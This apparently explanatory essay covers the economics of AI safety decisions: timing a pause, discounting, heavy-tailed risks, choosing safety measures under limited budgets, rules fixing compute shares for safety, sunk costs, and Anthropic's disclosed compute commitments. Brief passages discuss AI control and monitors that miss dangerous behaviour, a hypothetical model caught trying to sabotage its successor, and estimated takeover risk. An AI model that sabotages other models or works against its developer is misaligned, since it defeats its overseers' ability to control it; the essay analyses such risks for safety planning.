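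Bostrom also argues that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so the best time to pause is after building it but before releasing it widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer can choose this kind of delay by itself, and Bostrom thinks a pause in which a leading company uses up some of its lead risks fewer side effects than a government ban. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful developers or by coming so early that people won't agree to another.

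Delay can also add risk directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of running a model each month from the risk of each step up in capability. Slower development adds months of exposure but doesn't reduce the number of steps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests a pause by comparing the risk from this extra exposure with the later risk that the additional research removes. Suppose the remaining risk is 1%, and a month of research would cut it by a twentieth, or 0.05 percentage points. A one-month pause lowers total risk if running today's models for another month adds 0.02 points, but raises it if doing so adds 0.08.

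The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future people and most of what living people care about. He thinks many people would refuse even a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that extinction would deprive people who care about later generations of something life expectancy doesn't measure. Answering similar complaints in the comments on his paper, Bostrom says he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks it is one reasonable view whose consequences are worth working out. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

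That answer is fair to the paper, but it means it would be a mistake to quote the 97% as an acceptable risk. By the same arithmetic, a plan would be acceptable if it was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each.

### Future generations and discounting

Much of the disagreement about waiting is about which deaths count. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), weighs the danger from superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival. Its rule is to wait as long as another year of safety research would improve humanity's chances of survival by more than the other threats would reduce them that year. The calculation leaves out ordinary deaths because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

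If launching an AI now carries a 20% chance of disaster and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's method, which counts the deaths of everyone now alive, gives a wait of about 8 months. With the same AI risk, the best wait is about 29 years if only extinction counts and other threats have an invented 0.1% chance per year of causing it. The remaining risk at launch would then be just under 1%. Binder also warned that selfish people should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, which is a reason not to leave the choice to those who expect to gain the most.

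Counting future people as much as living people can make every other consideration irrelevant. Häggström recalls Bostrom's own 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that view, almost any delay is justified if it lowers the risk. Few governments or companies act as if they believe this, though most people would still regard extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

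Discounting gives costs and benefits less weight the later they come. At 3% a year, preventing a $10 billion harm 50 years from now is worth $2.3 billion today, and at 1% it is worth $6.1 billion. Economists discount partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Some also discount the future simply because it is later, which is harder to defend when the benefit is saving a life.

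The discount rate hardly matters for most of a developer's decisions. If the harm could come within two years, a 3% rate reduces the benefit of avoiding it by only about 6%. The rate matters much more in Bostrom's calculations, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies in centuries of extra life. Discounting those years favours waiting, and a 3% rate lengthens the 8.1-month wait in the table to 2.6 years. But if he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately.

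### Rare losses that dominate the average

An expected value can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. The table below compares two invented sets of odds. A harm ten times larger is a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed set, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed set.

| Size of harm | Thin-tailed chance per year | Expected loss | Fat-tailed chance per year | Expected loss |
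| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | $10 million | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0001% | $1 million | 0.04% | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.000001% | $0.1 million | 0.008% | $800 million |
| Total | | $111 million | | $1.5 billion |

If the table continued, the thin-tailed total would barely change, while the fat-tailed total would more than double with the next row and keep growing with each row after that. Years without a disaster provide little evidence about which set of odds is right, since both make a disaster unlikely in any given year.

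In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. When people learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary, extreme outcomes stay fairly likely in their estimates. If the harm from losing a little more also grows without limit as people approach having nothing, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guard against those outcomes. Weitzman could get a finite answer from ordinary cost-benefit analysis only by limiting how bad the worst case could be, and the answer depended heavily on that limit.

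William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if extreme outcomes are likely enough and the harm from losing everything has no upper bound. People don't treat that harm as unlimited, or they would spend without limit on protection against asteroids. Nordhaus also pointed out that society can learn about a slow problem and change course before the worst happens.

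Nordhaus's reply works well against the view that extinction has an infinite cost, because the cost is finite if each life has a finite value. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion (80,000 trillion). But at that value, the $40 million monitor would be worth its price if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 2 billion, and no test could show whether it did. His point about learning also applies less well to AI, since an escaped model or a new virus could do most of its damage before anyone changed course.

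A reviewer can calculate the result twice, once with the most extreme harms and once without them. If the monitor's benefits exceed its costs both times, the dispute about extinction doesn't affect the decision. If they do so only because of a tiny change in the chance of extinction, the company's leaders should know that they are relying on a guess about that change.

### Benefits that reviews leave out

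Even small "other benefits" in the basic rule can decide a close case. If the harm is valued at $1 billion, the small monitor fails the rule by $2 million a year, so it would pass if it also stopped $3 million of ordinary fraud a year.

Fewer outages and security breaches are easy to include because companies keep records of what past ones cost. Customer trust is harder to value. A bank might choose a developer because of its safety record, but if the bank would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, most of the developer's gain is the rival's loss. A reviewer should count the sale when assessing benefits to the company, but only the improvement in service when assessing benefits to society. A reviewer who has already counted customers lost after a disaster as part of the harm shouldn't count them again under trust.

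A developer that publishes its methods may help others much more than itself. If three other companies each save $20 million in engineering costs by copying its filter, society gains $60 million that won't appear in the developer's accounts.

The option to stop later may be worth more than any of these. Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $300 million but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $5 billion of harm. Releasing it to everyone now has an expected value of minus $200 million. A trial with a few customers would cost $30 million in delayed benefits. If the trial always revealed the flaw and the developer then withheld the model, the expected value would be $240 million. If it revealed the flaw only half the time, the expected value would be $5 million, so the quality of the trial matters as much as holding one.

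Safety tests can shorten the wait before launch as well as lengthen it. When Bostrom added tests to one version of his model, the average wait rose from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the risk at launch fell from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another version, the tests shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rose slightly. People were better off on average in both cases, because the tests led to quick launches of systems that looked safe and longer waits for those that didn't. But the tests help only if whoever runs them is prepared to act on a bad result.

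Economists disagree about how far this argument favours caution. Gan cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers, and work by Gans, who found that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about them mainly by using the technology. A small trial fits both findings when a flaw would show up among a few users, but not when it would appear only at large scale.

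### Should some harms have no price?

Many people object to putting a price on deaths at all. In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling argued that lives, health and nature are not goods for sale, and that giving them prices makes a moral decision look like a technical one. The extra pay a worker accepts for a dangerous job is a poor guide to what anyone owes the victims of a virus designed with the help of AI, because the worker agreed to the risk and the victims did not.

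The usual reply is that refusing to name a price still implies one. A developer that rejects the full monitor has declined to prevent a death for $4 million, and one that buys it has agreed to pay at least that much. Without an explicit price, the company might pay $50 million to prevent a death with one measure and refuse to pay $1 million to prevent a death with another. It could then save more lives with the same money by moving some of it from the first measure to the second. Laws can also imply prices. California's definition of a catastrophic risk lists 50 deaths or serious injuries alongside $1 billion of damage, which works out at $20 million per person, though the legislators probably didn't intend to put a value on life.

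The reply shows that a developer can't avoid trade-offs by refusing to write them down, but not that a large enough benefit entitles the company to put other people's lives at risk. Häggström thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and no value of a statistical life can replace that consent. A developer could accept his view and still use prices to choose between two safety measures, because both would reduce a risk that people never agreed to.

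## Choosing among safety measures with a limited budget

A developer can't adopt every safety measure that passes the basic rule, because its money, chips and experienced engineers are limited. The obvious method is to rank the measures by cost-effectiveness and adopt them from the top until the budget runs out. This works if the amount of risk a measure removes doesn't depend on which others the developer adopts, but it often does.

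### Four measures and $40 million

Suppose the chance of the $10 billion harm is 2% a year and the developer has $40 million a year to spend on reducing it. The developer is considering four measures. A prompt filter blocks dangerous requests, and an answer filter blocks dangerous answers. Better security makes the model's weights harder to steal. Identity checks prevent banned users from opening new accounts.

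| Measure | Cost per year | Risk removed if bought alone | Risk removed per $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt filter | $10 million | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| Answer filter | $10 million | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |
| Better security | $20 million | 0.40 points | 0.20 points |
| Identity checks | $10 million | None | None |

The two filters mostly catch the same people, so together they remove 0.55 points, not 0.95. Identity checks remove another 0.35 points with either filter in place, but are useless without one because the developer would have no grounds for banning anyone. Better security removes 0.40 points whichever other measures are in place.

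Buying all four measures would cost $50 million, so the developer has to leave one out. If it follows the ranking, it leaves out the identity checks.

| Measure left out | Total cost | Risk removed | Remaining chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | $40 million | 0.95 points | 1.05% |
| Answer filter | $40 million | 1.25 points | 0.75% |
| Prompt filter | $40 million | 1.20 points | 0.80% |
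| Better security | $30 million | 0.90 points | 1.10% |

The developer should buy the identity checks, which came last in the ranking, instead of the answer filter, which came second. This removes another 0.30 points of risk, worth $30 million a year, at no extra cost. If the developer later found another $10 million, it still shouldn't buy the answer filter, which would then remove only 0.05 points, worth $5 million.

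Recalculating the ranking after each purchase would solve the problem here. Once the developer has the prompt filter, identity checks remove 0.35 points per $10 million, security removes 0.20, and the answer filter removes 0.05. But it fails if two measures are each useless without the other, such as detailed logs and the staff to read them. Both would stay at the bottom of the list, so the developer would never buy either.

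Comparing whole sets of measures is safer than comparing measures one at a time. Four measures make only 16 possible sets, and 20 make about a million, which a computer can check quickly. Estimating how measures interact is much harder, since 20 measures form 190 pairs. A reviewer could start with pairs that protect against the same attack, where overlaps are most likely.

*Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013), a Pannell Discussions blog post on environmental spending, explains that no single formula can strictly rank projects that draw on two limited budgets. Suppose the developer also has only 55 engineers to spare, and the prompt filter needs 10, the answer filter 5, identity checks 10 and security 40. The best set in the table needs 60 engineers. The developer should now leave out the prompt filter, even though it removes the most risk per dollar.

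### Measures that fail together

Measures can also overlap by failing in the same circumstances. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that when the effects of measures are uncertain but correlated, buying from the top of a priority list may not produce the set that reduces risk most.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this concern to techniques for making AI models behave as their developers intend. A developer might choose between one technique that fails 1% of the time and ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, the chance of failure is only 1 in 10 billion. But if all ten always fail together, the chance is still 10%, ten times higher than with the single better technique, and the developer has paid for ten techniques instead of one.

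A less reliable measure can be the better purchase if it catches more of what existing measures miss. Suppose a developer's monitor misses 10% of dangerous behaviour. A second monitor built on the same model also misses 10% overall, but it misses 80% of what the first one misses, so the pair misses 8%. Instead adding a different kind of check that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first monitor, would reduce the share missed to 3%.

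Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the safety tax. They also found that some techniques are hard to combine. Training on human feedback and adjusting a model's internal signals both fit the way developers build models now, but other proposals would require a different kind of training. Because the analysis is theoretical, developers can use it to decide which overlaps to test for, but not to estimate how large those overlaps are.

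### Better techniques or a bigger budget

So far we have treated the developer's budget as fixed, but people who want more safety can also try to increase it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Usefulness could mean the speed of the developer's progress, for example, so a measure might reduce it as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20% would.

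In this model, a developer can become safer in two ways. Researchers can find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness to get more safety from the techniques it already has. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% slowdown for monitoring, which lowers its chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 1.2%. A better monitor might lower the chance to 0.8% with the same slowdown. The old monitor might also lower it to 0.8% if the developer accepted a 20% slowdown.

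A better technique, such as Anthropic's cheaper jailbreak classifiers, improves safety only if the developer spends at least some of the savings on more protection. The developer could instead keep its old level of safety and use all the savings to move faster.

Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer might behave as the model assumes. The first is that the developer may be reasonable but rushed. It agrees with the safety advocate about the risks and what matters, but has to keep developing AI, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Such a developer wants the most safety it can get for each month of delay.

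In this case, capability research can increase the safety budget. If each further gain in speed is worth less to the developer than the one before, a faster developer will give up more speed for safety. The effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

The second reason is limited political will. The developer cares less about these risks than the advocate does, but the advocate has some influence over the developer. For instance, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the developer improves its safety practices. If the developer will make concessions up to a certain total cost and lets the employees choose them, they will choose the ones that improve safety the most within that limit. Evidence of danger can also increase the budget by changing the developer's mind, and the developer may be grateful for it.

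### When the developer is trying to satisfy someone else

The tradeoff model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the advocate's. A developer facing critical but poorly informed staff will choose the measures that calm them at the lowest cost. A developer facing outside risk assessors will work on whatever the assessors can justify to their own audience. A law may require specific measures that legislators chose years earlier, partly because inspectors could check them. Lobbyists may also have changed those measures after legislators chose them.

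In the invented example, suppose a regulator can easily test filters and security but has no test for identity checks. A developer that wants the regulator's approval would buy the two filters and better security, the same inferior set that the simple ranking produced. A larger budget might not help, because the developer might spend the extra money on a third filter.

A legal limit on total risk would in theory solve this, since a developer would then look for the cheapest way to reduce risk. In its post, Redwood Research doubts that governments will set a limit that works. It expects AI companies to create a risk of AI takeover of around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed it. If a regulator did approve a company under such a limit, Redwood would therefore doubt the risk estimate rather than the limit.

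The post suggests that advocates can try to make companies want to reduce risk, or at least want to appear to, and then steer that motivation away from safety theatre. Or they can campaign for particular measures, considering how easy each is to explain and verify and who already supports it. The post also favours techniques that still work when a half-hearted company uses them, such as AI control, which tries to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe even if the model is working against its developer. Redwood researches AI control, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though outsiders can test a control measure more easily than they can test a model's goals.

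One reader objected that a larger safety budget isn't always good, even if safety is all anyone cares about. The post's appendix defines action risk as the chance that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk as the chance that other people cause one that the developer could have helped prevent. The reader argued that anyone who wants to avoid catastrophe should care about the total. A perfectly reasonable developer would already have minimised that total, so only better techniques could reduce it further, and pushing the developer to be more careful with its own AI would make the world more dangerous.

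Some invented figures show how this works.

| Developer's choice | Action risk | Inaction risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 3.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Short delay | 2.0% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Long delay | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

A developer that releases its model immediately should become more cautious, but one that has already chosen the short delay should not. The reader thinks frontier developers in practice create too much action risk, which justifies pushing for a larger safety budget now. The reader thinks this could reverse later, for example if developers became too reluctant to hand work over to AI systems that were safer than the alternatives.

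The objection's arithmetic is correct, but a company can too easily use it as an excuse. Inaction risk depends on what others would do, which is hard to check, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to overestimate that risk.

### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety research needs compute, which a developer can take from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources in a single-author preprint from November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and to write the code.

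The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion.

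A regulator chooses the split of compute that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking the extra compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also lengthens exposure to the models already in use. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. In the baseline, taking compute from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers.

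Slower research also costs customers something. They wait longer for better models, and longer for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute customers receive, so their gain at the end of the period is

√(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) – 1

Customers have 35.2% of the compute at the point of comparison. If they can then use all the compute that research frees, their share rises to 95% and they gain 64%. It is better to take the extra safety compute from customers now than to delay such a large gain. If they can use none of the freed compute, their share only returns to 45% and they gain 13%, so it is better to slow capability research. The funding threshold, where the two sources are equally good, is a gain of 34%, which corresponds to a share of 63.5%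 afterwards.

The 63.5% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the value of extra service to customers levels off faster than a square root, the threshold can rise above 100%, and capability research should bear the burden whatever share customers can use. The threshold can also rise above 100% if the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of their service, because each further cut hurts them more.

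The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64% of compute at the start. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, Anthropic should fund extra safety research by slowing its capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the share for research alone could be below 64%.

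### Spending early

The model's results are clearer on timing, and they favor using most of the extra safety compute early. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the risk, and this protection shrinks the later the knowledge arrives because less risk remains. Customers also lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. The rules below all reduce customers' service by the same amount, and all except full speed take the extra compute entirely from customers.

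| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Full speed is the comparison case and takes no service from customers. Varying the share over twelve stages, instead of keeping it constant, lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points without taking any more service from customers. Changing the share just once achieves most of that reduction, so a company could get much of the benefit from a simple rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14%.

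These percentages follow from assumed levels of risk and aren't predictions of how likely a catastrophe is. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the source of the 75%, which it gives "for the sake of example". In the same example, careful regulation could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works fairly well, and used the model to calculate how best to pay for it.

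The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where it continues, a constant safety share paid for by customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The 51% figure therefore deserves very little weight from a reader who doubts that safety will be solved by then.

The advice to spend early is more robust, but it depends on how much more productive safety research becomes. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the period, when smarter AI systems can help with this research. In Gan's baseline, the research never becomes more productive. He calculates that its productivity would have to more than triple over the period before it could be better to shift safety spending later relative to customer service. That seems possible when AI is supposed to speed up capability research tenfold in the same period.

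### Rules that fix a share

A much simpler approach is to require a fixed share of resources for safety and leave the details to the developer. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The research areas they list include understanding models' inner workings, reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. They cited the stakes and an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, but they didn't calculate whether a third was the right amount.

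OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute was also a fixed share, though of chips instead of money. AI Futures Project proposes two minimum shares that the US government could enforce, for example 70% of compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of the full-speed share in Gan's model.

Such rules measure what a company spends on safety, which is easier to check than how much risk the spending removes. But in the invented example, the two $40 million sets that include security and the prompt filter would satisfy the same spending rule, although one removes 0.30 points more risk than the other. A spending rule can also penalise efficiency. When Anthropic made its classifiers run on less compute, the change would have counted as a large cut under a rule based on safety compute.

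Companies can meet these rules without making anyone safer.

| Rule | What it counts | An easy way to meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third of the research budget for safety | Money spent on research | Relabel capability work as safety work |
| 25% of compute for safety research | Use of chips | Do safety research that also makes models more capable |
| 70% of compute for customers | Use of chips | Have an outside customer generate training data and sell it back |

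Relabelling is hard to prevent because much research serves both safety and capabilities. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, makes the model both safer and a better product. Companies' own records don't reliably separate the two either. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research relied on best-effort labels. In his model, the regulator gains more from knowing whether safety work also speeds up capabilities than from knowing whether that work is unusually unproductive.

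To discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies would also avoid testing their best models and newest methods on it, for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety research less relevant. AI Futures Project would set the minimum for safety compute at about 5% at first, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it towards 25% if the research proved useful.

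To stop companies from buying back training data, the proposal would ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check compliance, and whistleblowers would be a further safeguard.

A fixed share also stays the same when the danger changes. The think tank IFP suggests a conditional rule instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from that work into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid slowing research that isn't dangerous, but someone has to notice that a company has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for automated research suggests this won't be easy.

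AI Futures Project itself thinks a well-run limit on risk would be better than fixed shares. A company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could meet the limit by withdrawing that model, but the withdrawal would not count toward a fixed share. However, a limit on near-term risk gives a company little reason to fund research that might take five years to produce results. Ranking measures by risk removed per dollar has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate that figure for such early research. A minimum share is easier to justify for this long-term research than for filters and security, whose effects a developer can at least try to measure.

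## Sunk costs, binding contracts and earlier promises

By the time a developer reviews a safety measure, it has usually spent money on the model, signed contracts for chips and made public promises about its own conduct. The developer's decision can still change some of these, even though people often call all three sunk costs.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Does it belong in the comparison? |
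| --- | --- | --- |
| Money already spent | The cost of training a finished model | No, except for anything the developer could resell or reuse |
| Money owed whatever happens | A minimum payment for cloud computing | No, unless one of the options would leave the company unable to pay |
| Costs still avoidable | Next year's rent on a contract the company can end | Yes |
| Promises | A public pledge to fund safety research | Yes, through the consequences of breaking it |

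A bill that is the same under every option shouldn't affect the choice between them, even if it isn't due for ten years. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If it needed only $90 billion of services, it would still owe the other $20 billion, so it could use the spare capacity for safety research at no extra cost.

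A contract can combine costs a developer is committed to paying with costs it can still avoid. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips it has rented are available. From early 2027, either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. At any point after that, Anthropic will owe roughly the next three months' rent, about $9.3 billion, but can avoid later payments by giving notice.

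### Two invented decisions

Suppose a developer has spent $500 million training a model. Releasing it would earn $300 million but cause $400 million of expected harm, including harm to the public. The developer should not release the model as it stands, because that would make the world $100 million worse off. An executive's wish to recover some of the $500 million doesn't justify the release, because the total loss is $500 million if the company withholds the model and $600 million if it releases it.

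A $60 million fix would cut the expected harm to $100 million. Release would then be worth $300 million minus $60 million minus $100 million, or $140 million. The fix is also worth $140 million, because without it the developer would keep the model unreleased. The developer might claim that the fix is worth $240 million by comparing this gain with the $100 million loss from releasing the model unfixed, but it already knows that the unfixed model is too harmful to release.

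Once the developer has paid for the fix, the $60 million is sunk too. If the fix underperforms and leaves $250 million of expected harm, release is still worth $50 million, although the developer would not have bought the fix had it known. If the fix leaves $350 million of expected harm, the developer should withhold the model, even after spending $560 million on it.

Ignoring past spending can also favour finishing a safety measure that was a mistake to start. Suppose the developer of the monitor that costs $40 million a year has spent $30 million of the first year's budget when it finds that the year's benefit will be only $20 million, and that it will get none of this unless it finishes the work. It should finish, because spending another $10 million brings a benefit of $20 million. The following year it faces the full $40 million again and should drop the monitor.

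The answer for the first year changes if the developer can get some of the $30 million back. If it could sell the monitor's hardware for $15 million, it should stop, because finishing would cost the $10 million still to be spent plus the $15 million given up by keeping the hardware, or $25 million in total.

### Evidence that people count past costs

The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer. They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, after a rival had begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people said they would spend the money to finish it, compared with only 10 of 60 when the company had not yet spent anything.

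Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where they gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount on the $15 price. In the first half of the season, buyers who had paid in full went to 4.1 plays on average, and those with discounts went to about 3.3. All the buyers had been ready to pay full price, so a difference in enthusiasm shouldn't explain the gap. The gap largely disappeared in the second half of the season.

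Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is more relevant to executives because he varied who had made the first decision. He gave 240 business students the history of a company and asked them to split $20 million of research money between two divisions. In an earlier round, some had chosen which division to fund, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it $13.1 million on average, compared with $8.9 million from students who had inherited the choice. When it had done well, who had chosen it made little difference.

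Later evidence suggests that the sunk cost effect is real but often smaller. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined paying for the ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to go than people who imagined getting it free. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person from the paid-ticket group would be more inclined to go than one from the free-ticket group about 58% of the time.

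Friedman and colleagues found a much weaker sunk cost effect in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007). Participants dug for treasure in a computer game and could pay to move to another island. If they were trying to justify the expense, those who had paid more to reach an island should have stayed longer, but the effect was small and erratic.

Researchers studying real organisations have trouble separating bias from good reasons to continue. Staw and Ha Hoang reported in 1995 that professional basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, even after allowing for performance. But early picks might have had talent that the statistics missed. Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber tested such explanations in 1999 and found that the effect was weaker but still present.

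Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI executives deciding whether to release a model. Their decisions resemble those in Staw's experiment more than those in the treasure game, because the same people often approve the training and judge the result, and they get few chances to learn from repeated mistakes. This similarity is a reason to look out for the bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

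### When past spending is useful information

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that paying attention to past costs can be rational. Past spending can help a company judge whether a project will succeed. It can also leave the company with less money or time to start something else. And people who see the company finish what it starts may be more willing to work with it.

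To illustrate the point about information, suppose a developer thinks four outcomes are equally likely: a new safeguard will work after $20 million of research, after $40 million, after $60 million, or never. Success is worth $50 million.

The first $20 million has a 25% chance of producing the safeguard. The project isn't worth starting, because the developer would lose $7.5 million on average even with the best plan for when to continue. But if it has already spent $40 million without success, either the next $20 million will produce the safeguard or no amount will, and the two are equally likely. A 50% chance of success is worth $25 million, which is more than the $20 million it costs, so the developer should continue. If that fails too, it should stop, because more spending won't produce the safeguard.

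The developer continues after losing $40 million because of what it learned from its failures about spending the next $20 million, not to justify the money already lost. An outsider might mistake this for the sunk-cost fallacy. The developer should be able to write down its reason without mentioning how much it has spent.

McAfee and his co-authors' argument about reputation also applies to safety. Researchers who have seen a developer abandon three safety projects may refuse to relocate for a fourth. Finishing a project of little direct value could then be worthwhile because it helps the developer recruit. The developer should estimate that benefit like any other, since an executive who can add an unspecified amount for reputation can make almost any bad project look worthwhile.

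### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute

Anthropic's contracts for chips and data centres are by far the largest disclosed commitments that bear on its safety decisions. Press reports put their total at between about $450 billion and $800 billion, mainly because the reports counted different contracts and relied on different drafts. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Anthropic left the total blank in its public prospectus of 26 October.

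thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier draft, which put cloud agreements at around $450 billion, while The New Republic credits the same newspaper with a figure of $475 billion. In a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said it expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. The figure of roughly $800 billion comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which added up every deal named in the October prospectus.

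The amounts for individual suppliers explain most of the differences. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The list of what the first total includes is an inference, based on the listed amounts adding up to it.

| Supplier | Total of $475 billion | Total of $518 billion | Total of about $800 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google cloud services | 114.5 | 111.1 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | 110 |
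| Microsoft | 44.9 | 31.4 | 44.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 120.5 | 84.5 | 120.5 |
| Nscale and Lambda | 85.9 | Not counted | 85.9 |
| Broadcom equipment leases | Not counted | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| AMD | Not counted | 20 | 20 |
| Google chips due in 2028–2031 | Not counted | Not counted | 125–150 |
| Sum | 475.8 | 518.2 | 782–807 |

Another report, by Fortune, put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, this total combines $417 billion of agreements with the cost of the chips due in 2028–2031.

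A week later, in an amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic filled in the figure it had left blank. It disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases through 2045, almost all for computing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This total excludes the chips due in 2028–2031, so it isn't simply an update of the $800 billion. It must include around $250 billion or more from deals that aren't in the table.

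Anthropic can't avoid most of these payments. About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the table if the SpaceXAI and AMD agreements are the exceptions. Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the later $895.4 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76%, did not.

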